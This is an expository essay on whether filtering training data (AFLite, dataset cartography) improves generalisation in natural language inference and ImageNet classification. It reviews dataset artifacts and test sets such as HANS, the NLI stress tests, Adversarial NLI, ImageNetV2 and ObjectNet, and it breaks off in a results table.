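# Testing whether filtered training data improves generalisation in natural language inference and image classification

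## The question and the terms it needs

Data filtering means using a program to score each example in a training set, then training a model on a subset chosen by those scores. Some people filter to save computing time, and others to remove wrong labels. Filtering can also be used to improve generalisation. In that case, people remove examples that a simple model predicts easily, hoping that the trained model will rely less on accidental regularities in the data and so do better on data from elsewhere. Researchers have tested whether this improves generalisation in natural language inference and image classification, two tasks with large training sets whose regularities are fairly well known.

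### Natural language inference

In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, so the label is entailment. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true of the same scene, so the label is neutral. "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of that scene, so the label is contradiction.

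These sentences come from the instructions that Bowman, Angeli and colleagues gave to the people who wrote the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). Each worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, read the caption of a photograph without seeing the photograph, then wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 sentence pairs, with 550,152 for training and 10,000 each for development and testing. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers each chose a label afresh, and at least three of the five labels agreed for 98% of those pairs.

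Photo captions describe concrete scenes in short sentences and contain little about time, belief or possibility. To cover more of the language, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI), presented in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They again collected three hypotheses for each premise, but took the premises from ten genres of American English, including telephone conversations, government documents, travel guides and fiction. MultiNLI has 392,702 training pairs and 20,000 each for development and testing. The training set includes only five of the genres, so the test set has a "matched" half from those five and a "mismatched" half from the other five.

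### Image classification

An image classifier assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. The standard training set is ImageNet, a name used for two datasets. The full database held 14,197,122 images in 2014, sorted under 21,841 concepts from WordNet, a lexical database of English. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out, however, that people usually mean a smaller benchmark from 2012 when they say a model was "trained on ImageNet". That benchmark has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images.

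Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe how the organisers collected and labelled the images. They searched several image search engines for the name of each class and its synonyms, in English and in translation. Mechanical Turk workers then judged whether each candidate image contained the object, and the organisers included an image only if a convincing majority agreed that it did. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels.

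The workers who made the NLI datasets wrote new text to fit a label, while the ImageNet workers confirmed labels on existing photographs. Accidental regularities got into both kinds of data, but in different ways.

### Artifacts

An artifact is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but is not part of the task. Many papers call it a dataset bias or a spurious correlation. In NLI, the clearest demonstration is the hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier trained on the hypotheses and labels with every premise removed. Entailment is a relation between two sentences, so a classifier given only one of them should score about a third, the accuracy of guessing among three balanced labels.

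A classifier that sees only the hypothesis does far better than guessing. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) tested fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. Given only the hypothesis, it reached 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label gives 34.3%. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched half and 52.3% on the mismatched half. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) reports a higher hypothesis-only score on SNLI, 72.0%, for RoBERTa, a stronger, pretrained language model.

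The cues come from the habits of people who had to write three sentences quickly. To find them, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ]

The value is zero when word and label are independent, and it rises as the word predicts the label more strongly. Negations such as "nobody", "no" and "never" are associated with contradiction, since the easiest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) lists word pairs, including "nobody is", that occur only with contradiction. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" are associated with entailment, and an added reason or purpose with neutral. Length also helps predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis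 in SNLI has nine tokens (words or punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Some of these patterns may come from the instructions, whose sample entailment contains both "animals" and "outdoors" and whose sample neutral sentence ends in a purpose clause. NLI data written by language models has similar patterns. The classifiers in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also predicted labels well from machine-written hypotheses alone.

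A high hypothesis-only score proves that the cues are in the data, but not that a model with access to both sentences uses them. To test whether models do, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into the examples that fastText had classified correctly without the premise ("Easy") and the rest ("Hard"). The best of the three full NLI models they tried scored 93.4% on Easy and 72.7% on Hard. We would expect such a gap if the model relied on the cues, although examples without them may also be harder for other reasons.

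Image backgrounds are the nearest visual counterpart. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and fish, removed the object from each image, and trained models on what was left. The models classified about 40–50% of images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Xiao and colleagues also tested whether ordinary ImageNet models use this signal by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. Accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower when the new background came from a random class than when it came from the object's own class. Calling a background an artifact still takes some judgement, because fish do live in water and people also use context to recognise things.

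Texture is the more famous example, but it is disputed. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, named one of the two objects, it followed the texture 77.9% of the time, while people followed the shape 95.9% of the time. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture in those images also fills the background and carries fragments of shape, so they suppressed one cue at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but only 28% when they cut the image into small patches and shuffled them, which destroys local shape.

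### What different test sets measure

An in-distribution (ID) test set comes from the same source as the training data. It contains the same artifacts, so a high ID score does not distinguish a model that depends on them from one that has learned the task. ImageNet's own validation set counts as ID because the organisers gathered its images by the same procedure as the training images, though separately.

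An out-of-distribution (OOD) test set covers the same task as the training data but was collected or constructed independently of it. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar definition. The mismatched half of MultiNLI has genres that never occur in training, but the paper treats it as ID because full models do almost as well on it as on the matched half. The hypothesis-only classifier also lost less than two points between the halves, so the writers' habits evidently carried over to the new genres along with the writing task. To detect reliance on an artifact, a test set has to break the link between the artifact and the label, and new subject matter may not do that. A stress test breaks one such link on purpose. HANS, for example, targets the tendency to predict entailment whenever the two sentences share most of their words.

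An adversarial test set consists of examples that people wrote or selected because particular models got them wrong. For Adversarial NLI, people wrote the hypotheses in three rounds. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) explains that ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 unaltered photographs selected because ResNet-50 classifiers got them wrong. Such sets remain hard for recent systems. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), the open language model OLMo 3 32B scores 90.8% on MultiNLI with no examples in its prompt, but 74.0%, 61.1% and 56.8% on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI. "Adversarial" describes how somebody picked the examples and "OOD" describes where they come from, so an adversarial test set can be OOD or, like the Hard part of SNLI, in-distribution. Scores on adversarial sets depend on which models were used to build them, and a low score for one of those models, or for a close relative,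 is partly a result of how the set was built.

The word "adversarial" has another use that causes confusion. In much of the literature an adversarial example is an ordinary input plus a tiny change computed to fool one model. Given a classifier f and an image x with true label y, the attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than a small bound ε, such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

This measures how stable the model's output is under small changes to inputs it already handles. The background and the object both stay in place, so the result gives little evidence of which one the model relies on.

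In practice, too, making a model robust to perturbations does not reliably make it robust to natural shifts. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that adversarial training (training on perturbed images) lowered accuracy on hard natural photographs like those in ImageNet-A. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found more broadly that techniques which help against synthetic perturbations bring little or no consistent gain on shifts that arise from real data. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that resistance to worst-case perturbations does guarantee a degree of resistance to random noise. But that guarantee does not extend to changes of setting, pose or genre, which are not small when measured by ‖δ‖.

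### The hypothesis behind filtering, and its two forms

Le Bras and colleagues argue that models rely too heavily on artifacts instead of learning features that transfer to other data. If they are right, training on fewer examples with artifacts should help, because the model can no longer rely on the easy cue and must learn something else that predicts the label. The filters use models to identify these examples because the cues are varied and even the most revealing words in SNLI are fairly rare, so a short list of forbidden words would not be enough. AFLite, the algorithm that Le Bras and colleagues study, repeatedly removes the examples whose labels simple classifiers predict most reliably. Dataset cartography, from Swayamdipta and colleagues, sorts examples by how confident and how steady a model's predictions are during training.

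An experiment by Xiao and colleagues supports part of this argument, that training data shape which cues a model uses. Their model, trained on images with randomised backgrounds, reached only 15% accuracy on backgrounds alone, and it beat a normally trained model by 17.3 points on test images with random backgrounds. But replacing the background of every image is a much stronger intervention than deleting some of the images, and it also lowered the model's accuracy on the original photographs.

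Gururangan and colleagues had already considered deleting the Easy examples from NLI training sets but were doubtful. If every contradiction containing the word "no" were removed, "no" would occur mostly with the other two labels, creating a new artifact in the opposite direction. Models can also learn true relations from Easy examples. The word "animal" predicts entailment partly because a dog is an animal, and a model that is never trained on such pairs may not learn that relation.

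Filtering also leaves less data, and for this reason "does it improve generalisation?" is really two questions. Write A(D) for the accuracy on some OOD or adversarial test set of a model trained on the full dataset D, A(F) for the same model trained on the filtered subset F, and A(R) for the same model trained on a random subset R with as many examples as F. Then

A(F) − A(D) = [A(F) − A(R)] + [A(R) − A(D)].

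A(F) − A(R) is the effect of choosing these examples rather than a random set of the same size. A(R) − A(D) is the effect of having fewer examples, and it is usually negative. Showing that the filtered subset F beats a random subset R of equal size does not show that it beats the full dataset D, or vice versa.

Compared with training on the full dataset, filtering lowered the test score in one published result and raised it in another. Le Bras and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier, on the 40% of ImageNet that AFLite kept, and tested it on ImageNet-A. It scored 10.4%, against 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for the full dataset. Selecting examples with AFLite rather than at random added 1.9 points, but reducing the dataset to 40% had taken away 12.1. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the third of SNLI with the least steady predictions and tested it on NLI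 Diagnostics, an independently built test set. It scored 63.5%, against 60.4% for a random third and 61.8% for the full dataset (each figure is the best of three runs). Selection added 3.1 points, more than the 1.4 lost by using a third of the data, so the filtered third scored higher than the full dataset.

In both cases the filter picked better examples than random selection would have, but someone with the full dataset would have had a reason to discard two thirds of it only in the SNLI case.

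## Choosing test sets for natural language inference

Filtering the training set can raise a model's score on one test set and lower it on another, because the test sets expose different failures. NLI Diagnostics is a broad collection that targets no single artifact, and training on the filtered third of SNLI gave a higher score on it than training on the full dataset. HANS and the NLI stress tests target particular shortcuts. Adversarial NLI and two subsets of SNLI contain pairs that were hard for particular models.

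### HANS and word overlap

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) contains examples that test for three versions of the word-overlap shortcut, described in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a model assumes that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words, so it wrongly infers "The doctor paid the actor" from "The doctor was paid by the actor." Under the subsequence heuristic, it assumes that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words, so it wrongly infers "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced." Under the constituent heuristic, it assumes that a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it, such as "the artist slept" in "If the artist slept, the actor ran."

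Training on MultiNLI encourages a model to learn the lexical overlap heuristic. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs in which the heuristic gives the right label and only 261 in which it gives the wrong one. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, found nearly the same split. Among pairs whose hypothesis contains only words from the premise, they counted 2,139 entailments, 69 neutral pairs and 172 contradictions, so guessing entailment is right about nine times in ten. About half of the 261 exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"). A model can learn to predict contradiction for those and keep using the heuristic everywhere else. All these pairs make up well under 1% of the training set, so getting the exceptions wrong barely lowers accuracy on an in-distribution test.

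To build HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each heuristic, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A program generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000, half of them entailments. Every noun in the core vocabulary is a plausible subject for every verb, so a model cannot use the relative likelihood of events to find the answer. Each verb also had to appear at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training set in every grammatical construction in which HANS uses it, so that models would not fail simply because a usage was missing from their training data.

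HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction is often unclear for such sentences. If the judge helped the actor, the claim that the actor helped the judge could be neutral, because both may be true, or a contradiction, because people would normally take the first claim to imply that the second is false. For a model with three labels, McCoy and colleagues take the highest-scoring label and count both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. They also tried adding the neutral and contradiction scores together, and training with the two labels merged, but neither made much difference.

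When HANS was released, all four models tested on it had learned from MultiNLI to predict entailment for nearly every example. One was BERT, a pretrained language model that was then state of the art and scored 84.1% on MultiNLI. It was always wrong when the hypothesis swapped subject and object. It did better on some other templates, scoring 39% when the premise joined two nouns with "and", and about 50% when the hypothesis came from a clause beginning with "unless" or "if". Always answering entailment scores 50% on HANS as a whole, so some later papers, including Le Bras and colleagues', report only the non-entailment half. On that half, RoBERTa-large trained on all of SNLI scored 88.4% for lexical overlap, but 28.2% for subsequences and 21.7% for constituents. Averaging these scores would hide that the model had mostly overcome the first heuristic but not the other two.

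Some HANS sentences are hard for people too. Mechanical Turk workers scored 76% on HANS, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of 200 participants for failing simple control questions. Workers from the same marketplace scored 92% on MultiNLI, and three trained linguists scored 97% on HANS. The Mechanical Turk workers were almost as accurate on HANS entailments (75%) as on non-entailments (77%), so their mistakes probably didn't come from relying on word overlap.

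The most useful property of HANS for a study of filtering is that its scores change with the composition of the training data. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the MultiNLI training set, BERT did very well on HANS, while its MultiNLI accuracy moved only from 84.1% to 84.4%. Zhang and Pavlick showed the opposite effect by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, an open language model, on machine-written pairs in which every entailment had full word overlap and no other pair did. The model's accuracy on the non-entailment pairs with lexical overlap fell towards zero. If a filter changes how often overlap occurs with entailment by enough to affect a model, the model's HANS score should change too.

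### The stress tests, and the objection that they are artificial

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) sampled 100 pairs misclassified by the best sentence-encoder model on MultiNLI and sorted them by probable cause. Word overlap accounted for 29% and negation for 13%, while 26% had no obvious cause. They then wrote programs to generate large numbers of pairs for the causes that a program could reproduce.

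Their competence tests require some reasoning. The antonymy test replaces a word with its opposite, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story", and has 3,295 pairs, all labelled contradiction. The numerical test has 7,596 pairs built from algebra problems, with all three labels. For example, "Tim has 350 pounds of cement in 100, 50, and 25 pound bags" entails that Tim has less than 750 pounds.

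The distraction tests add a statement that is always true to every pair in the MultiNLI development set, so the correct label does not change. The word overlap test adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis, the negation test adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, and the length test adds "and true is true" five times to the premise. The noise test puts a typing error in one word, turning "the" into "teh".

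Every model that Naik and colleagues tried lost accuracy on every test. The model whose mistakes they had studied scored 74.2% on the matched half of the development set. Its accuracy fell to 51.1% with typing errors, 48.2% with the longer premise, 47.2% on word overlap, 39.5% on negation, 21.2% on numbers and 15.1% on antonyms. Guessing would give 33%. On the antonym pairs, most of the models' errors were false entailments, as we would expect from models that rely on word overlap, since the two sentences differ by a single word.

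The names of the distraction tests can mislead. The word overlap test adds a phrase to the hypothesis, which lowers its overlap with the premise, whereas HANS has full overlap. A model that depends on overlap will therefore tend to label true entailments neutral in the word overlap test and non-entailments as entailed in HANS. The negation test has a more serious problem, because a low score is poor evidence that a model treats negation as a sign of contradiction. Naik and colleagues expected the word "not" to make models predict contradiction, but they found no increase in false contradictions. The extra errors were false neutrals, as in the word overlap test, so the additional words probably mattered more than the negation.

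People don't normally write "and true is true", so a model may fail because the sentence is strange. To address this objection, Naik and colleagues ran a human check. Annotators agreed with the official label on 91% of the word overlap pairs and 85% of the length pairs, close to the usual agreement on MultiNLI, and judged only two of 100 generated items ungrammatical. People can therefore ignore the added phrase, but the check doesn't explain why a model cannot.

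*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (2019) investigates why a model fails a stress test by fine-tuning it on a small number of the test's items and measuring its accuracy again. On the word overlap and negation tests, this closed the gap between the stress test and the ordinary test, so the models could do the task and had failed because nothing in their training data resembled the items. On the numerical test, fine-tuning also closed the gap, but accuracy on the original data fell.

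A model can learn something very narrow from such exposure. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple recurrent network on pairs containing "and false is not true", and its accuracy on the negation test rose from about 51% to 69%. When they changed the phrase to "and green is not red", it scored 49%, so the network had learned to ignore only the original phrase.

A similar objection applies to HANS, since a model trained on HANS-like pairs might just memorise thirty templates. McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving some templates out of the added training data. BERT then scored 97% on one kind of non-entailment it had not trained on ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", "The doctors saw the manager"), up from 25%. But it scored 0% on entailments with a passive premise, probably because all the remaining passive premises in its training data were labelled non-entailment. Some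 of what BERT learned also carried over to a separate set of sentences about comparisons, where the added pairs helped greatly on short sentences and modestly on long ones.

I think this objection matters less for filtering than for augmentation. Filtering only selects from pairs that people wrote for SNLI or MultiNLI, none of which were generated from the HANS templates or had Naik's tautologies deliberately added. If a model trained on the selected pairs improves, it cannot be because it memorised the format of the test. But strange wording may still lower every model's score and so shrink any difference between them.

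### The GLUE diagnostics

NLI Diagnostics, also called the GLUE diagnostics, is part of GLUE, a suite of language understanding tasks. Its handcrafted examples are meant to give a separate score for each kind of meaning that a sentence pair depends on. Le Bras and colleagues report four kinds: lexical semantics (the meanings of words), predicate-argument structure (who did what to whom), logic, and knowledge of the world. In an invented example of the logic category, "Some guest left early" entails "Some guest left", but "No guest left early" does not entail "No guest left".

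RoBERTa-large trained on all of SNLI scored 72.6% on predicate-argument structure, 65.7% on lexical semantics, 57.8% on logic and 51.8% on knowledge. The low score on knowledge may have little to do with artifacts, because a model can fail those examples by not knowing a fact. Le Bras and colleagues expect SNLI's artifacts to be less common in independently built sets like this one, but note that such sets might have their own biases.

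### Subsets of SNLI that models find hard

SNLI-hard is the Hard part of the SNLI test set, made up of the pairs that fastText mislabels when it is given only the second sentence. It contains a little over 3,000 pairs, roughly a third of the test set, with the usual three labels. For example, it would include the contradiction "Two dogs are running through a field" and "The pets are sitting on a couch" if fastText guessed neutral from the sentence about the couch.

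SNLI-hard is useful because its premises are still photo captions and the same workers wrote its hypotheses, so a change of genre can't explain why a model does much worse on it than on the rest of the test set. But it removes only the cues that a weak classifier, fastText, can find in one sentence. Word overlap is a relation between two sentences, so fastText couldn't detect it, and a model can rely on overlap and still do well on SNLI-hard.

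Le Bras and colleagues built a harder subset by running AFLite on SNLI with features from RoBERTa, a much stronger model that reads both sentences. They kept 92,000 of the 550,000 training pairs and filtered the development set the same way. AFLite removed pairs such as "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" and "A man smiles". It kept the pair "People are throwing tomatoes at each other" and "The people are having a food fight", which requires knowing what a food fight is.

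RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% when trained and tested on the original data to 62.6% when trained and tested on the filtered data. Losing training data explains only a small part of this drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random 92,000 pairs. The other 26 points combine the effects of training on filtered pairs and testing on them, which cannot be separated using these scores.

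Human accuracy, measured from the five labels annotators originally gave each pair, also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. A label can be hard to predict because the pair lacks an artifact or because the label is doubtful, and AFLite keeps both kinds of pair. For example, it kept a pair with the premise "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech", which is labelled neutral, though many readers would call it entailment. Another drawback, which Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge, is that the filter may remove examples that are easy for legitimate reasons.

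Filtering also changed the balance of labels, leaving many more neutral pairs than contradictions, which makes it harder to tell how much artifact is left. The accuracy of a RoBERTa model that saw only hypotheses fell from 72.0% to 48.5%. Guessing would give about a third if the three labels were equally common, but after filtering they are not, so some of the difference between 48.5% and a third may come from guessing the most common label.

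### Dependence on the model that chose the examples

An extreme case shows why sets like these are hardest for models that resemble the one used to build them. Suppose that a set contains exactly the pairs that a model M got wrong. Then M scores zero on it, and the score of another model M′ is

P(M′ is right | M is wrong).

Suppose also that both models score 90% on ordinary data. M′ will then score 90% on the new set if its errors are independent of M's, and zero if they are the same. M′ is equally good in both cases, so its score on the new set depends on how different it is from M as well as on how well it does the task.

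AFLite is less extreme than this, because it removes pairs that simple classifiers can predict from M's features, and the models then train from scratch. The same effect still appears when Le Bras and colleagues build the filtered set with three different models. ESIM, the weakest, is an older recurrent network that they used with GloVe word vectors for filtering and ELMo word vectors for testing.

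| Model tested | Original SNLI | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with BERT | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 88.7 | 61.5 | 54.2 | 51.9 |
| BERT | 91.3 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 | 62.6 |
| People | 88.1 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

Changing the filter from ESIM to BERT lowers BERT's score by 12.9 points, but lowers ESIM's and RoBERTa's by only about 7.5 each. Changing it from BERT to RoBERTa lowers RoBERTa's score by 8.8 points, BERT's by 4.8 and ESIM's by 2.3. In both steps, the score that falls most is that of the model whose features the new filter uses.

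The choice of filter changed the margins between the three models but not their ranking, which is the same in every column. RoBERTa leads BERT by 4.2 points on the set filtered with ESIM, by 9.6 on the one filtered with BERT, and by 5.6 on the one filtered with RoBERTa. These three models differ a lot in strength, and I would not expect the order to be as stable for models that are close together, as they usually are when someone compares two training subsets. The filtering procedure also affects scores. When Le Bras and colleagues used a single model and removed the most predictable pairs in one pass, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the resulting set, nearly ten points more than on the set of the same size from the full algorithm.

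### Adversarial NLI

Over the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, the writers tried to fool increasingly strong models. The premises came from Wikipedia, news and other sources, and each pair has one of the usual three labels. In one first-round pair, the premise describes an American football player's career, and a model has to calculate from the details when that career ended.

RoBERTa-large did badly on all three rounds soon after their release. It scored 58.5%, 48.3% and 50.1% when Le Bras and colleagues trained it on SNLI and then fine-tuned it on each round's training data.

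There is a reasonable case against using such data as a benchmark. The method ensures that the pairs are hard for the models available at the time, but not that they cover the task in sensible proportions. Writers will reuse whatever trick works, and pairs that test something important will be missing if the model already handled them. The mixture of different kinds of difficulty also makes a low score hard to interpret. HANS can show exactly which construction a model gets wrong, whereas a score of 50% on Adversarial NLI does not identify any particular weakness.

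The case for using the third round of Adversarial NLI is mostly practical. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested open models from the Llama and Mistral families on several NLI datasets and found that this round had the clearest room for improvement. Even the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, did not exceed 70% accuracy. Larger models also did better than smaller ones, so the scores depended on something that improves with general ability, and not only on how much a model differs from the models the examples were written to fool.

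Some of the labels are open to dispute, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error is due to the models. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, describe a pair about a film recognised in the Academy Awards category for foreign-language films. GPT-4o concluded that the film was not in English, which seems reasonable, but the official label disagreed. They also found errors where the model had used facts that are not in the premise, such as what it knew about a film director. The task does not allow this, so a model can lose points even when the facts it uses are true.

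A few doubtful pairs do not establish a high error rate, and Honda and Oka chose their test sets, including Adversarial NLI, for the quality of their labels. There is better evidence of label disagreement for MultiNLI. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 pairs that the largest Llama model had got wrong and found some ambiguity in every label. They used ChaosNLI, which has 100 new human labels for each of more than 1,500 MultiNLI pairs and as many SNLI pairs. In one example, 31 of the 100 people agreed with the model's "wrong" answer, and in another the majority did. ChaosNLI does not include Adversarial NLI, so it does not show how many of Adversarial NLI's labels people would dispute.

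### Scores of recent language models

Companies that release large language models have mostly stopped reporting NLI scores. According to Madaan and colleagues, by late 2024 GPT-3 was the only large language model whose release paper had included any. Honda and Oka give some of the more recent figures on the sets described here. They put eight solved examples in the prompt and averaged over four random draws of examples and test items, with up to 500 test items per draw. The table gives accuracy in per cent, rounded to whole numbers because the standard deviations are mostly between one and four points.

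| Model | SNLI | HANS | Stress tests | Adversarial NLI, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91 | 88 | 78 | 71 | 61 | 62 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90 | 87 | 84 | 74 | 64 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87 | 73 | 80 | 69 | 62 | 60 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 85 | 81 | 74 | 70 | 60 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 60 | 75 | 66 | 56 | 49 | 50 |

BERT failed almost completely on HANS, but newer models do not. Memorised test items are unlikely to explain the improvement, at least for models like those that Madaan and colleagues trained themselves, since they found almost no HANS text in the training data. Adversarial NLI remains the hardest of these sets, and *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* reported scores in the same range for OLMo 3 32B in 2026. All the models in the table date from 2024 or early 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so current systems may score higher.

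The prompt also makes a large difference to scores. Honda and Oka had models write out a reason for each possible label before choosing one. This raised Gemini 2.0 Flash from 73% to 85% on HANS, and GPT-4o from 71% to 77%, 61% to 68% and 62% to 68% on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, but it lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90% to 83% on SNLI. Because the prompt alone can change scores this much, it would be a mistake to compare them directly with those of a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on a filtered dataset. The RoBERTa model has learned the task from its training pairs, and a filtering study is meant to measure the effect of choosing those pairs.

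### What each set can reveal about a filtered model

HANS is the best choice for testing whether filtering has made a model less dependent on word overlap. A gain on the non-entailment pairs is convincing only if accuracy on the entailment pairs does not fall, because a model that simply predicts entailment less often will do better on the non-entailment pairs and worse on the entailment pairs. HANS does not test whether a model relies on cues within the hypothesis, such as negation or length.

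SNLI-hard does cover those cues, but all its pairs come from SNLI, so a gain on it is not evidence of transfer to new data. It can also overstate the benefit of a filter. If the filter removes training pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier predicts correctly, the training and test pairs have been selected in much the same way, and the model may benefit from the match. The problem is worse with AFLite-filtered SNLI when AFLite has also chosen the training set. The filtered training and test pairs then share even the surplus of neutral labels, so the test set is in-distribution for the model trained on filtered data but not for the one trained on all of SNLI. AFLite-filtered SNLI is useful for showing how much of a benchmark score came from predictable pairs, but it should not be used to decide which of those two models generalises better.

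On the distraction tests, the drop in accuracy caused by the added phrase is more informative than the score. Each pair also exists without the phrase, so a researcher can measure this drop by testing the same model on both versions. A model trained on filtered data may have a lower score than the full-data model but a smaller drop, which would mean that the phrase affects it less but it is worse at the underlying task. Results on the antonymy test are harder to interpret because its only label is contradiction. Training on a subset with few contradictions could make a model predict that label less often, which would lower its accuracy on antonyms even if its ability to recognise them were unchanged.

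The GLUE diagnostics come closer to testing generalisation as a whole because they were not built using the SNLI procedure. Their categories help to locate a gain, but they sort pairs by the kind of meaning involved, not by artifact. A higher score on logic, for instance, does not show which shortcut, if any, the model has stopped using.

Adversarial NLI has much longer premises than SNLI, so a model trained only on SNLI captions may fail because of the length, regardless of which pairs the filter kept. For the same reason, Honda and Oka took the examples in their prompts from Adversarial NLI's own training data. Fine-tuning on that data before testing, as Le Bras and colleagues did, reduces the mismatch, but a gain would then mean that the filtered subset is a better starting point for further training, not that the model can handle such pairs without having seen any.

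## Choosing test sets for image classification

If filtering works, a model trained on the filtered images will depend less on the usual background, pose or texture of each class. To detect this, a test set for ImageNet models must keep the ImageNet classes and change one of those features. People have made such sets by repeating the original collection procedure, staging photographs, substituting drawings, damaging images with a program, or keeping only the images that a particular model gets wrong. These methods expose different weaknesses, and scores on some of the sets also depend on abilities that have little to do with artifacts.

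### ImageNetV2

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNetV2 by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. It has the same 1,000 classes, with ten images each. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they report that a broad range of models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images than on the old ones.

Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy dropped because the new images were slightly harder and the models could not generalise even to this small change. Another possible cause was that years of tuning against the old test images had fitted the models to them, but then improvements on the old images should have carried over poorly to the new ones. Instead, the order of the models barely changed, and each point gained on the old set came with more than a point on the new one. The size of the drop is disputed. *Natural Adversarial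 Examples* cites a later estimate of less than 3.6% by Engstrom and colleagues.

For a study of filtering, ImageNetV2 works mostly as a second in-distribution test. It repeats ImageNet's collection procedure, so its images probably have the same usual backgrounds and poses, and a model's accuracy on the ImageNet validation set predicts its accuracy on ImageNetV2 well. (Effective robustness, the accuracy a model has beyond such a prediction, depends on a regular trend like this one.) If a model trained on filtered data loses accuracy on the validation set, it will most likely lose accuracy on ImageNetV2 too, whether or not it has stopped using artifacts.

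### Staged photographs, drawings and corruptions

Crowd workers took the ObjectNet photographs with their phones, while the organisers controlled the background, object rotation and viewpoint (*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, 2021). A model that recognises chairs partly because they stand upright on a floor can't rely on that cue in ObjectNet. ObjectNet has 313 classes, 113 of which match ImageNet classes.

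Two other sets change how an image depicts the object. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-Sketch has black-and-white sketches of all 1,000 classes and is about as large as the ImageNet validation set. A sketch has no colour and little of the object's normal texture, so a model has to use shape.

ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of the ordinary ImageNet validation images. According to *RobustART* (2021), it applies 15 types of corruption, drawn from noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions, each at five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of every image.

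*ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested six classifiers on several of these sets and on ImageNet-A. The oldest is AlexNet, from 2012. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, a network that does not use convolutions. CLIP, from OpenAI, was trained on images and captions collected from the web, and classifies an image by finding the class name that best matches it. The other five models were trained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

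| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2 | 14.2 | 21.1 | 10.1 | 1.8 |
| VGG-16 | 71.4 | 28.3 | 27.0 | 16.8 | 2.7 |
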